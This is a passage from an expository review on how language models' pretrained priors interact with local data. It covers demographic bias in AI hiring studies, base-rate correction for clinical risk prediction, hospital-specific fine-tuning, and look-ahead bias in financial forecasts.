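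A model's bias for an occupation is the difference between how often the model picks that occupation with a male pronoun and with a female one. Sivakumar and colleagues measured this bias both from the probabilities the model gave to each sentence and with a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but the bias can still shrink. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% with the multiple-choice prompt, while the correlation was 0.94.

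In-context examples had a similar effect. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 of them, and the most effective set contradicted the stereotypes and concentrated on the occupations with the largest biases. It reduced the average bias from 28% to 15%, but the correlation never fell below 0.90. Instructions had less effect than examples. In an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), the researchers asked the same model to promote gender equality, which lowered its bias by only two percentage points. Asking it to embrace misogyny raised the bias by five points.

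Most of the bias appeared in sentences that did not determine the answer. Without examples, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 49% on these ambiguous sentences and 7% on clear ones. A model may likewise rely more on its prior when a résumé leaves out something the employer wants to know.

Steed and colleagues' result is consistent with this one, because prompting leaves the associations from earlier training in place, whereas fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies changes them. But the experiments also differ in other ways. RoBERTa is much smaller and was trained to fill in blanks, and Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences for both measurements, which makes a high correlation more likely. Neither team fine-tuned and prompted the same model on the same task, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from the method of adaptation.

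### Post-training as a source of priors

Post-training, which is also part of the prior, made little difference to the occupational stereotypes in Sivakumar and colleagues' tests. It lowered Mistral 7B's average bias from 41% to 34%, and the correlation between the base and post-trained versions was 0.99. Post-training seems to have changed choices between job applicants more.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 frozen models on 24,024 pairs of invented applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair differed only in the name, one common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) invited applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It made different decisions about the two applicants in only 5.8% of pairs, but in those it favoured the white name about twice as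 often as the Black one.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results could be chance given the number of models tested. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names to 0.61 in favour of Black names in GPT-4o mini (2024), then to almost nothing in GPT-5.4 mini (2026). The gender gap changed similarly. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

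The claim that hiring bias has changed direction therefore rests on a single model from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the change, but they did not test any base models, and the models they compared also differ in size and pretraining data. A model's bias may also change direction between hiring and other decisions. Llama 3.1 8B (2024) favoured Black names more than any other model here, yet it was also the model that denied more mortgage applications from minority neighbourhoods.

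*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Wang, Shen and Thaler asked 29 frozen models to choose between pairs of invented applicants in 177 US occupations. Each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status. In ten matched pairs of models, post-training increased women's advantage by 396%, Black applicants' advantage by 413% and disabled applicants' disadvantage by 152%.

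These percentages are large because the effects in the base models were tiny. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, if two equally qualified applicants differed only in gender, the base models would pick the woman about 50.6% of the time and the post-trained models about 53.2%. A Black applicant's chance of being picked over a white one rises from about 50.5% to 52.4%, and a disabled applicant's chance against one without a disability falls from about 49.1% to 47.8%.

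The base models also barely responded to qualifications, so their choices were close to random, and random choices cannot favour anyone. Post-training multiplied the weight on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, on gender and race by about 5, and on disability by 2.5. Much of the increase may therefore reflect models learning to do the task at all. Relative to qualifications, gender and race gained only a little influence, and disability lost some.

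Wang and colleagues also removed all work experience from some résumés, which also hid the applicants' skills. For these résumés, post-training introduced extra penalties of 1 to 2 percentage points in an otherwise even choice for women, Black applicants and disabled applicants. Human employers who know little about an applicant can likewise fall back on beliefs about the applicant's group.

The reason disability fared worse is less certain. In the safety portion of the post-training data for Olmo 3 (2025), 4.6% of samples mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race, and even less text argued for disabled people's equal standing. This scarcity fits the results, but Wang and colleagues did not change the data and retrain the model to test whether it was the cause.

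Bone and colleagues found that post-training can remove one bias while adding another. They signalled applicants' race and gender through names and their age through graduation dates. The base version of Granite 4 (2025) called back Black applicants 6.5 percentage points less often than white applicants, while the post-trained version called them back 1 point more often. Post-training also increased the model's bias against older applicants from zero to 10 points. In Olmo 3, most of the bias against older applicants appeared during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also did most to make the model choose applicants based on skills.

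Post-training also made the models agree with one another more, which matters to someone applying to many employers. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the competitor. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% with base models to 17.3% with post-trained ones, mostly because the models agreed more about who was qualified. Among the post-trained models, this share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

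### A model trained on hiring data

Training on hiring records could replace some of these general assumptions with information about real applicants. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared Match Score, a model trained on past hiring data, with frozen general models that received no examples. All four authors work for Eightfold, which owns Match Score, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

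The test used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and contact details removed. To measure fairness, the researchers calculated the share of each group that scored at or above the median, then divided the lowest share by the highest. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

| Model | AUROC | Ratio by gender | Ratio by race | Ratio by race and gender together |
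|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score ranked candidates better than any general model and had the most even scores by race, although GPT-4o was more even by gender. GPT-4o had a low ratio for race because 76.6% of Asian candidates reached the median, compared with 59.3% of Native American candidates. The rates for Black and white candidates were close, at 65.9% and 68.5%. The ratio doesn't account for qualifications, so a difference between groups might reflect the jobs they applied for.

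The outcome in this test was whether a candidate got an interview, an offer or a job. Match Score had therefore learned from the same kind of decisions it was tested on, which helps in predicting recruiters' choices but not necessarily in finding good workers. The candidates also came from Eightfold's own audit data. If recruiters saw Match Scores when choosing whom to interview, the scores influenced the outcomes they were later used to predict.

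The comparison also cannot show that hiring data corrected a pretrained prior, because Match Score is not a fine-tuned version of any of the general models. Training on past hiring data can even create a bias. Anzenberg and colleagues mention an Amazon tool, reported in 2018, that learned from historical data to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

### What anonymised résumés still reveal

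Removing names, as Eightfold did, leaves other signs of who an applicant is. In Singapore, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026, *Small Changes, Big Impact*) wrote 100 résumés without names and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with men or women. They kept the work history and qualifications the same and tested 18 frozen models.

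All the models tested could infer ethnicity and gender with few errors, scoring an F1 of at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. F1 penalises both missed and mistaken classifications, and a score of 1 means there were none.

Gemini 3 Flash (2025) could infer ethnicity from languages alone, scoring about 0.97, compared with 0.13 when it had none of the added details. For gender, it relied on several weaker cues. It scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 once activities were included, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Deleting one of these sections would therefore hide gender less than deleting the languages would hide ethnicity.

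The details also affected decisions. When models compared each variant with the plain résumé, variants associated with Chinese men did best and those associated with Indian applicants did worst. When models scored résumés separately, Chinese men again ranked highest on average, and Malay women ranked lowest. The gap in win rates between the best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Asking for a short explanation before the decision raised the average gap to 7.2 points, although it narrowed for some models and widened for others.

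Job relevance might explain part of the preference, since a robotics club could suggest technical interest, but it cannot explain all of it. In a separate test on four models, the stated languages were the only difference and no job required a particular language, yet the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often. Tan and colleagues chose deliberately stereotyped details, so real résumés would probably give weaker signals. They also did not compare base and post-trained models, so it is unclear whether the preference came from pretraining or post-training.

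A model fine-tuned on anonymised local records could still learn from the same cues. Steed and colleagues' classifier learned from them in the biographies, and deleting the pronouns did not prevent a gap between men and women.

### Missing performance records

Few hiring studies have data on how people performed after being hired. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually compare models with human ratings or past hiring decisions, both of which can be biased or wrong.

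Castleman and colleagues avoided the problem by taking a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removing some required qualifications or adding some preferred ones, so they knew which version was better. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), used without further training, chose the better résumé 96% of the time, and smaller and older models generally did worse. When two résumés were equally good, the models often picked one instead of declining to choose. This is a minimum test, because real applicants rarely differ so simply.

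Experiments with matched résumés can show that a model treats groups differently. But without performance records, no one can tell whether the model's general knowledge about occupations helps an employer choose better workers, or how many local records it would take to improve on that knowledge. When a fine-tuned model departs from past hiring decisions, it is also unclear whether the model or theemployer was wrong. Even an employer with good performance records has them only for the people it hired.

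General knowledge about hiring can also fail in a particular job. Earlier research found that work experience moderately predicts performance. *Decision Traces* (2026) linked screening data to later outcomes for insurance agents, and its results complicate this finding, at least when experience is measured by keywords in an application.

*Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) has data on which workers stayed in their jobs at several employers on a Mexican hiring platform, including a coffeehouse chain, a clothing retailer and a consumer goods company. Some of the data came from before the employers used the platform's assessment to screen applicants, so the assessment had not determined who was hired. The researchers built a separate retention model for each employer, and the models' predictions for the same applications differed. A general model that ranked applicants the same way for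 every employer would therefore be wrong for at least some of them. But retention is only one part of performance, and these models used assessment answers without work histories, so the results do not show how a language model fine-tuned on each employer's résumés would compare.

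## Medicine and local disease rates

Hospitals record deaths, diagnoses and readmissions far more completely than employers record job performance, so medicine is better suited than hiring to comparing general knowledge with local outcomes. Medicine also shows how general knowledge can mislead without any stereotype. A model can have accurate information about what a disease looks like and still wrongly estimate a patient's chance of having it, because the disease is more common in some places than in others.

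### Correcting a prediction for the local rate

Suppose 90% of people with a disease have certain symptoms, as do 10% of people without it. In a country where 10% of people have the disease, 100 out of every 1,000 people have it and 900 don't. Each of these groups includes 90 people with the symptoms, so someone with the symptoms has a 50% chance of having the disease.

Suppose the prevalence (base rate) of the disease in a clinic's region is only 2%. Among 1,000 people there, 18 of the 20 with the disease have the symptoms, and so do 98 of the 980 without it. A person with the symptoms therefore has an 18 in 116 chance, or 15.5%, of having the disease. The symptoms still occur in 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it, but a model that predicts 50% at this clinic gives a probability about three times too high.

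The clinic can correct the prediction without knowing how common the symptoms are:

> corrected odds = predicted odds × (local prevalence odds / prevalence odds the model assumes)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 50% prediction has odds of 1, a prevalence of 10% has odds of 1/9 (0.111), and a prevalence of 2% has odds of 2/98 (0.0204). The corrected odds are 1 × 0.0204 / 0.111, or 0.184, which is a probability of 0.184 / 1.184, or 15.5%.

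The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A patient's odds of disease are the prevalence odds multiplied by how many times as common the symptoms are among people with the disease as among people without it. Here that multiplier is 90/10, or 9. Dividing the model's predicted odds by the prevalence odds it assumes leaves this 9, and multiplying by the local prevalence odds gives the patient's odds at the local disease rate.

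The correction keeps patients in the same order, so a hospital that checks only AUROC will not notice that a model assumes the wrong prevalence. The error shows up in precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B (2024) to predict type 2 diabetes from hospital notes. At one US hospital, the model flagged 79% of the patients who were later diagnosed and 54% of those who were not. Half of the test patients were later diagnosed, so the model's precision was 60%. At the US diabetes prevalence of 11.6%, its precision would be about 16%. That figure is rough because the 11.6% includes people who already have a diagnosis and so don't need screening.

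### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if the symptoms are as common in one population as in the other, both among people with the disease and among people without it. If the clinic sees patients at an earlier stage, when only 60% of those with the disease have symptoms, the true chance is 10.9%, and the corrected figure of 15.5% is too high. If a different local illness causes the same symptoms in 20% of people without the disease, the true chance is 8.4%.

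Referral can also violate the condition, as it may have for the heart patients Hegselmann and colleagues studied. Among candidates for a heart procedure, even people without heart disease have symptoms that suggest it.

A less obvious error is to correct for the local disease rate when the patient's record already explains why that rate is different. Suppose a disease affects 18% of people over 60 and 2% of everyone else, wherever they live. In a country where half the people are over 60, the prevalence is 10%. In a university town with almost nobody over 60, it is 2%. If a model knows that a patient is 30, it already predicts 2%, which is right. Correcting for the town's lower prevalence would count the effect of age twice and lower the prediction to 0.4%.

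The clinic also has to know what prevalence the model assumes. If the model has learned well from a random sample of records, this is about the share of cases in those records. If override has kept the model near its pretrained prior, the assumed prevalence lies between the prior and the local rate. For a frozen model, someone has to measure the assumed prevalence.

### The rates that models carry

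In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared how diseases vary between racial and gender groups in pretraining text, language models and US health statistics. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for these groups in The Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection. They also measured the probability that frozen models assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and ranked the groups by the result. Consistent national statistics were available for only 15 of the diseases.

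The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of groups that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Among general models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, the highest tau against the real rates was 0.33 and the median was −0.05, which means almost no relationship. The rankings from Llama 2 70B (2023) came no closer to the real rates after instruction fine-tuning, training on human feedback or further training on medical text.

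The models' rankings also changed with the language of the question, although real differences in US disease rates do not. Versions of Qwen1.5 (2024) mostly put Asian people first in English and Chinese, but Black people first in Spanish and French.

Part of the mismatch may arise, though, because the example sentence is about which group most patients belong to, whereas the statistics give the rate within each group. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people belong to a group with a disease rate of 8%, and 10 belong to a group with a rate of 15%. The first group has 48 patients and the second has one or two, so patients are usually from the first group even though the second has the higher rate. In The Pile, white people were the group mentioned most often near 87 of the 89 diseases, while Indigenous people often had the highest rates in the statistics. The counts for white people also include phrases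 such as "white blood cells". *Cross-Care* is therefore good evidence that these older models didn't represent disease rates consistently, but weaker evidence about how wrong a particular diagnosis would be.

A model can also be right about which sex has a disease more often but exaggerate the difference. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 (2023) to write short case descriptions of people with rheumatoid arthritis, 97% of the patients were women, compared with about 66% in reality. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* and report the same tendency in a frozen OLMo 7B (2024). It made 94% of multiple sclerosis patients women (about 76% in US studies) and 98% of sarcoidosis patients women (about 64%).

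A model would not necessarily use these shares in diagnosis, since a writer who wants a typical patient might reasonably choose a woman every time. If OLMo did use them, it would put the multiple sclerosis rate among men at a quarter of its true level, because men were only 6% of its patients with the disease, instead of 24%.

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested a model's built-in associations about diabetes more directly. In their demographic prior probing, they gave a frozen Llama 3.1 8B (2024) a patient's race, ethnicity or gender and no clinical information. US diabetes rates are highest among Black adults and lowest among white adults, and men have a higher risk than women. Some of the model's answers matched this pattern, but others put prevalence higher among white people than other groups, or risk lower for men than for women. The model always produced its most probable next word, so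 random sampling cannot explain the contradictions.

Chaturvedi and colleagues give examples of conflicting answers but don't report how often they occurred, and a model's written explanation may not reflect what determines its score. Even so, the result is a problem for the base-rate correction, because there is no single prevalence to divide by if the assumed prevalence changes with the wording of the prompt.

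Adding demographic details to full patient notes improved the language models' predictions overall, but its effect on demographic groups differed between the two hospitals. At the US hospital, it widened the gaps between men and women and between racial groups. In records from a Boston hospital, it narrowed the gender gap and shifted predictions most strongly in favour of Asian patients. If the models were applying a general fact about group risk, their predictions should have shifted in a similar direction at both hospitals, unless the notes at one of them already contained that information.

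### Changing only the country

A model might infer a local disease rate from a patient's country. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, tested how the stated country affects screening for chronic kidney disease, using data on 284 people from a district in Bangladesh. They gave two frozen models, Qwen3 8B (2025) and Mistral 7B (2023), nine facts about each person, such as age group, diabetes and blood in the urine, and asked for a yes or no. They then repeated the test with 25 other countries in place of Bangladesh.

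The comparison covered the 156 people, 65 with kidney disease and 91 without, whom both models had classified correctly when the stated country was Bangladesh. Qwen3 still identified all 65 cases when the country was India, China or the United States, but it identified 59 for Finland, 51 for Afghanistan and 50 for Norway or Iceland. Mistral's classifications hardly changed, except that it wrongly classified 20 of the 91 people without kidney disease as having it when the country was the United Arab Emirates.

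A model can be right to change its answer when the country changes, because prevalence can differ. Suppose a person's symptoms multiply the odds of kidney disease by 9. At a prevalence of 12%, the chance of disease is 55% and the best answer is yes, but at 8% the chance is 44% and the best answer is no. The models were given only indirect signs of kidney disease, so prevalence was relevant. If they had been given the blood and urine tests that define the disease, the country should have made almost no difference.

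However, the change is legitimate only if it follows the real rates, and Qwen3's changes did not. Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives have relatively high rates of kidney disease, yet the model missed more cases for them than for Finland, Italy and France, where the rates are much lower. It also treated Afghanistan almost the same as Norway. Munira and Kabir conclude that the country names acted as cues unrelated to epidemiology. A legitimate change also requires that the patient's record leave out whatever causes the difference between countries. If Norway had less kidney disease only because fewer Norwegians had diabetes, a model given the patient's diabetes status should ignore the country.

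The design may make the effect look more harmful than it is. The models started with every case right, so any changed answer counted as an error. Another 47 people with kidney disease were left out because at least one model had missed them when the country was given as Bangladesh, and naming a different country might have corrected some of those answers. The patients were also Bangladeshi, so even a perfect reasoner would have made mistakes when given a false country. The evidence against Qwen3 is therefore the pattern across countries, not the 15 lost cases. Yes-or-no answers also don't show how far each probability moved, which a hospital would need to know to compare the change with a difference in prevalence.

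### What a hospital's own records add

The longest series of experiments on local training comes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues pretrained a small language model, NYUTron, on 7.25 million of the system's clinical notes. They then fine-tuned it on labelled notes to predict, among other things, which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

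With all the labelled notes, NYUTron reached an AUROC of 0.80. A conventional model that used four standard risk factors, including length of stay and recent emergency visits, scored about 0.05 lower. With 100 or 1,000 labelled notes, the two models scored about the same. The conventional model was also built on general knowledge, since earlier research had identified the four factors.

With pretraining, NYUTron reached an AUROC of about 0.75 using 10,000 labelled notes, while the same network with random starting weights needed 100,000. Networks pretrained on books, encyclopedia articles and biomedical papers did about as well as the one with random weights. A network whose pretraining included clinical notes from Florida did worse than NYUTron with 1,000 labelled notes from New York, but caught up as the number of labelled notes grew. These networks are far smaller and older than current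 models, which may benefit more from pretraining on general text.

The same hospital system later built Lang1, a family of larger models pretrained on a mixture of web text and its own records. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) compared Lang1 with general models on five tasks, using patients from 2024. Frozen models, including DeepSeek R1 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024), predicted death in hospital very well, with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but none exceeded 0.72 on the other four tasks.

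After fine-tuning, the billion-parameter version of Lang1 beat the best frozen model on every task. Its advantage was only 0.02 for predicting death but 0.24 for predicting whether an insurer would reject a claim. This difference makes sense because the signs that a patient is dying are much the same everywhere and have been written about at length, whereas claim rejections depend on particular insurers and on how the hospital writes its paperwork.

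Throughout pretraining on the hospital's notes, Lang1's reading comprehension improved, but its predictions on these tasks stayed close to chance or below it. To predict better, the model needed notes labelled with outcomes. With more than 360,000 labelled notes, the pretrained model's AUROC for readmission was still 0.07 higher than that of a model with random starting weights.

General models also improved with fine-tuning, but Lang1 still scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher than fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B (2024) and of a DeepSeek R1 model with 70 billion weights (2025). The larger model may have been at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues trained it with low-rank updates to only part of each layer, and they cut every note to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so it could not benefit from its ability to read long documents. The results therefore favour hospital pretraining, but they don't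 show how well a fully fine-tuned large model would do.

### Moving a model to another hospital

In the NYUTron experiments, local labels helped even within one city. A model fine-tuned on patients from a Manhattan hospital predicted readmission there better than one fine-tuned on patients from Brooklyn, and the Brooklyn model did better in Brooklyn. This held regardless of which hospital's notes the model had seen in pretraining.

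The Lang1 experiments also covered a more distant hospital, Beth Israel in Boston. Lang1 fine-tuned on New York patients ranked Boston patients by readmission risk almost as well as Lang1 fine-tuned in Boston, with an AUROC 0.01 lower. For Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning in New York gave an AUROC 0.03 higher than fine-tuning in Boston. The New York dataset had 8.6 times as many labelled examples, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers cut it to the size of the Boston dataset. A large, nearly local dataset can therefore be more useful than a small local one.

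These comparisons measured ranking, so they could not show whether the probabilities were right. About 11% of the New York patients returned within 30 days, compared with 6% in the Boston dataset. If a New York model gives a patient a 20% chance of readmission, the base-rate correction lowers it to about 11% for Boston.

Predictions of death show the limits of the correction. In New York, 1.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 10.55% in the Boston data. The correction would raise a New York model's 10% prediction to about 40%. But the Boston patients were all in intensive care, where even survivors are much sicker than most people in an ordinary ward. Their notes describe this, so a New York model would already give many of them a high risk, and the correction would count their condition twice. A hospital in this position needs to compare predictions with outcomes among its own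 patients before it applies any formula. Recalibrating the model on local outcomes is one of several remedies.

### Frozen models on patient records

Chaturvedi and colleagues compared frozen, fine-tuned and specialised models on 291 patients from Beth Israel, about half of whom later developed type 2 diabetes. They trained the specialised model, HiTGNN, on local records. It turns each note into a network of medical events and their order.

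| Model | Training on these records | AUROC | Future cases flagged | All patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | None, frozen | 0.58 | 23% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | None, frozen | 0.55 | 18% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | None, frozen | 0.54 | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (2024) | None, frozen | 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (2024) | Fine-tuned | 0.64 | 47% | 37% |
| HiTGNN (2025) | Trained | 0.67 | 52% | 40% |

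The two largest frozen models flagged 13% and 15% of the patients, much closer to the national prevalence of 11.6% than to the 50% of the sample who were future cases. They may have applied a roughly correct national rate to this sample, but the match could be a coincidence, since the smaller frozen models flagged quite different shares. The two largest models also had trouble telling which patients were at risk, as their AUROC was little better than chance.

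Newer models do better in some comparisons. For the ClinicRealm benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tested 15 general language models, 5 smaller ones of the same type as NYUTron, and 11 conventional methods. On clinical notes, frozen versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 (both 2025) clearly beat the smaller models, even though those had been fine-tuned. On structured records, such as tables of test results, specialised models did better when they had plenty of training data. With little data, the frozen language models often beat the conventional ones.

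The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the New York results. The fine-tuned models in New York were trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled notes from the same hospital system, and the strongest frozen models there were older. Frozen models also did nearly as well as Lang1 at predicting death, so a benchmark with many such tasks would favour them. A hospital with a large archive still has good reason to fine-tune, particularly for outcomes that depend on how it operates. The case for using a frozen model is stronger now than when *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models pretrained on clinical text could match or beat much larger general ones.

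### Rare diseases, small hospitals and free text

General knowledge is hardest to replace when a hospital has almost no cases. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a hospital that sees 50,000 different people a year can expect one case every two years. That is too few cases to fine-tune a model or to show what the disease usually looks like.

The base rate matters even more for such diseases. Suppose a disease affects one person in 100,000, and a set of symptoms is 1,000 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. A patient with those symptoms has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. A model that behaved as though the disease affected one person in 1,000 would predict about 50%. Models could plausibly make this error, because doctors publish case reports about unusual patients and rarely about ordinary ones, so rare diseases probably appear far more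 often in medical text than in clinics.

A small hospital can rely on general knowledge for what the disease looks like and on local records for how common it is. Estimating a frequency takes far fewer records than training a model. If 20 of 1,000 local patients have a disease, the prevalence is 2%, with a margin of error from about 1.1% to 2.9%. The 50% prediction from the first example would then fall to between 9% and 21%. That range is wide, but it rules out the original 50%, provided the disease looks the same locally. With no local cases, the hospital would have to use a rate from a region or a similar hospital.

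Training on labels from related outcomes may also help. Fine-tuning Lang1 on readmission alone improved its predictions on the other four tasks, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this could be useful for rare conditions, although they did not test any. Another option is to pretrain on records from other hospitals. *A multi center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* adapted a model pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to other hospitals, and cites earlier evidence that such models need fewer labels. Even so, NYUTron's AUROC for readmission was only 0.57 after fine-tuning on 1,000 Boston patients, and it took 10,000 to reach 0.66.

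Language models usually do best with free text, but clinical notes are full of shorthand. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models interpreted clinical jargon better when it appeared more often in pretraining text, but that jargon common in real notes was often rare there. They also found that a noticeable share of the pretraining documents supported disputed medical claims, which models could then repeat. A general model may therefore recognise a textbook description of a disease but misread a particular ward's abbreviations for it. This is one reason pretraining on a hospital's own notes helped most when labels were scarce.

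## Forecasting and remembered outcomes

A hospital that predicts readmissions learns within a month whether it was right. Researchers testing a forecasting model seldom want to wait for outcomes, so they usually run it on past years. If the model is pretrained, its training text may already describe what happened in those years.

Pretrained knowledge can override a forecaster's data in two ways. The model may recall the outcome, which improves its results in tests on past events but doesn't help it predict future ones. Or it may apply general expectations, such as that a rising series will keep rising, which can help or harm a real forecast.

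### A forecast of the past

In this invented example, a chain of bicycle shops sold 10,000 bicycles in 2019, and its sales had been growing by 2% a year. The obvious forecast for 2020 was 10,200. Then the pandemic increased demand for bicycles, and the chain sold 14,200.

In 2026 the chain tests a language model trained on text up to 2024 by giving it only the 2019 records and asking for 2020 sales. The model predicts 13,200 bicycles, an error of 1,000, compared with 4,000 for the obvious forecast, so it looks four times as accurate. This is look-ahead bias, and news articles about bicycle shortages would be enough to cause it even if the model had never seen the chain's own accounts. When the chain asks about 2027, no such articles exist and the advantage disappears.

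The test also wrongly rewards a model for departing from the records. The 2019 records pointed to 10,200, and the model did well because it predicted a different figure. A company that picks its forecasting model by results on past years may therefore pick the one most likely to override the company's records.

Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably help. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models still recalled economic figures after such an instruction.

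### Measuring what a model remembers

Gao and colleagues developed a test for whether memory affects a model's forecasts. They treat a forecast as the sum of two parts:

> forecast = honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted at the time. L is the strength of the model's memory of that company and date, from 0 to 1, and γ is the extent to which the model uses such memories when it forecasts. For the bicycle chain, the honest forecast was 10,200 and the surprise was 4,000. The model forecast 13,200, which is the honest forecast plus three quarters of the surprise, so γL was 0.75. Memory multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γL)², which here reduces it to a sixteenth of the honest forecast's error.

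To measure L, the researchers gave a frozen Llama 3.3 70B (2024) only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and the model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". L is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". For example, on 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares roughly quadrupled at one point the next day. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999.

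The forecasts themselves came from a separate prompt. The model classified 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for a company's shares. The researchers then fitted a regression, with adjustments for each company and date:

> next-day return = a × forecast + b × L + c × (forecast × L)

If memory plays no part in the forecasts, c should be zero. It was 0.162, clearly distinguishable from zero, and a was 0.141. The estimated next-day return was therefore 0.141 percentage points higher for a good headline than for a neutral one when the model had no memory of the day, and 0.303 points higher when its memory was complete. A one-standard-deviation increase in L raised the forecast's effect by about 32% of its average size.

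A second application used earnings call transcripts to predict companies' capital spending two quarters later. The increase here was 12%, and the evidence was weaker. The model seldom recalled anything about capital spending, with L below 0.2 in 96% of cases.

These percentages do not measure the share of accuracy that comes from memory. The proof behind the test shows only that a positive c indicates some contamination, and it gives no estimate of γ. Volatility could also explain the main result, since L averaged 0.88 in 2020, when share prices swung wildly, and news may move prices more in such a year. The recall query by itself is firmer evidence because it contains no news. Its answers predicted returns only on the half of company-days with the higher L.

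Llama 3.3's training data end in December 2023, and L fell sharply after that, never exceeding 0.0001 for any company-day in 2024. The coefficient c also stopped being significant, but this adds little because a regression cannot measure the effect of a quantity that hardly varies. The forecasts still worked in 2024, when a one-step change in the headline signal went with a return 0.44 points higher, compared with 0.21 before the cutoff. Comparing only the two periods would therefore have shown no look-ahead bias, although the more detailed test points to some.

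### Models with a dated cutoff

A cleaner way to measure the bias is to compare two models whose training text ends at different dates. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion weights, on web pages collected up to yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Post-training could have introduced later knowledge, so they built each model's practice questions and answers from pages from its cutoff year, using only words from the source page and a list of connecting words.

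The models then classified 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the uncontaminated test, each headline was classified by the model from the year before it appeared. In the contaminated test, the 2024 model classified all of them. None of the models had been fine-tuned on returns.

| Measure | Honest test | Contaminated test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra next-day return per standard deviation of the signal | 0.283 points | 0.330 points |
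| Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on the signal | 3.20 | 3.65 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its variability. By the first measure, later text made the signal look 17% stronger.

Yan and colleagues emphasise a much larger figure, a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points, which is easy to misread as the total gain. It comes from a regression on the honest signal and on the difference between the two signals:

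> return = β₁ × honest + β₂ × (contaminated − honest)

Rearranging the right side gives (β₁ − β₂) × honest + β₂ × contaminated, so β₂ is the weight on the contaminated signal when the honest one is also available. Two equally good and equally honest models would also produce a positive β₂ if they made different mistakes, because combining them would give better forecasts than using either alone. The premium therefore shows that the 2024 model adds information to the earlier models, but not that all of this information comes from memory.

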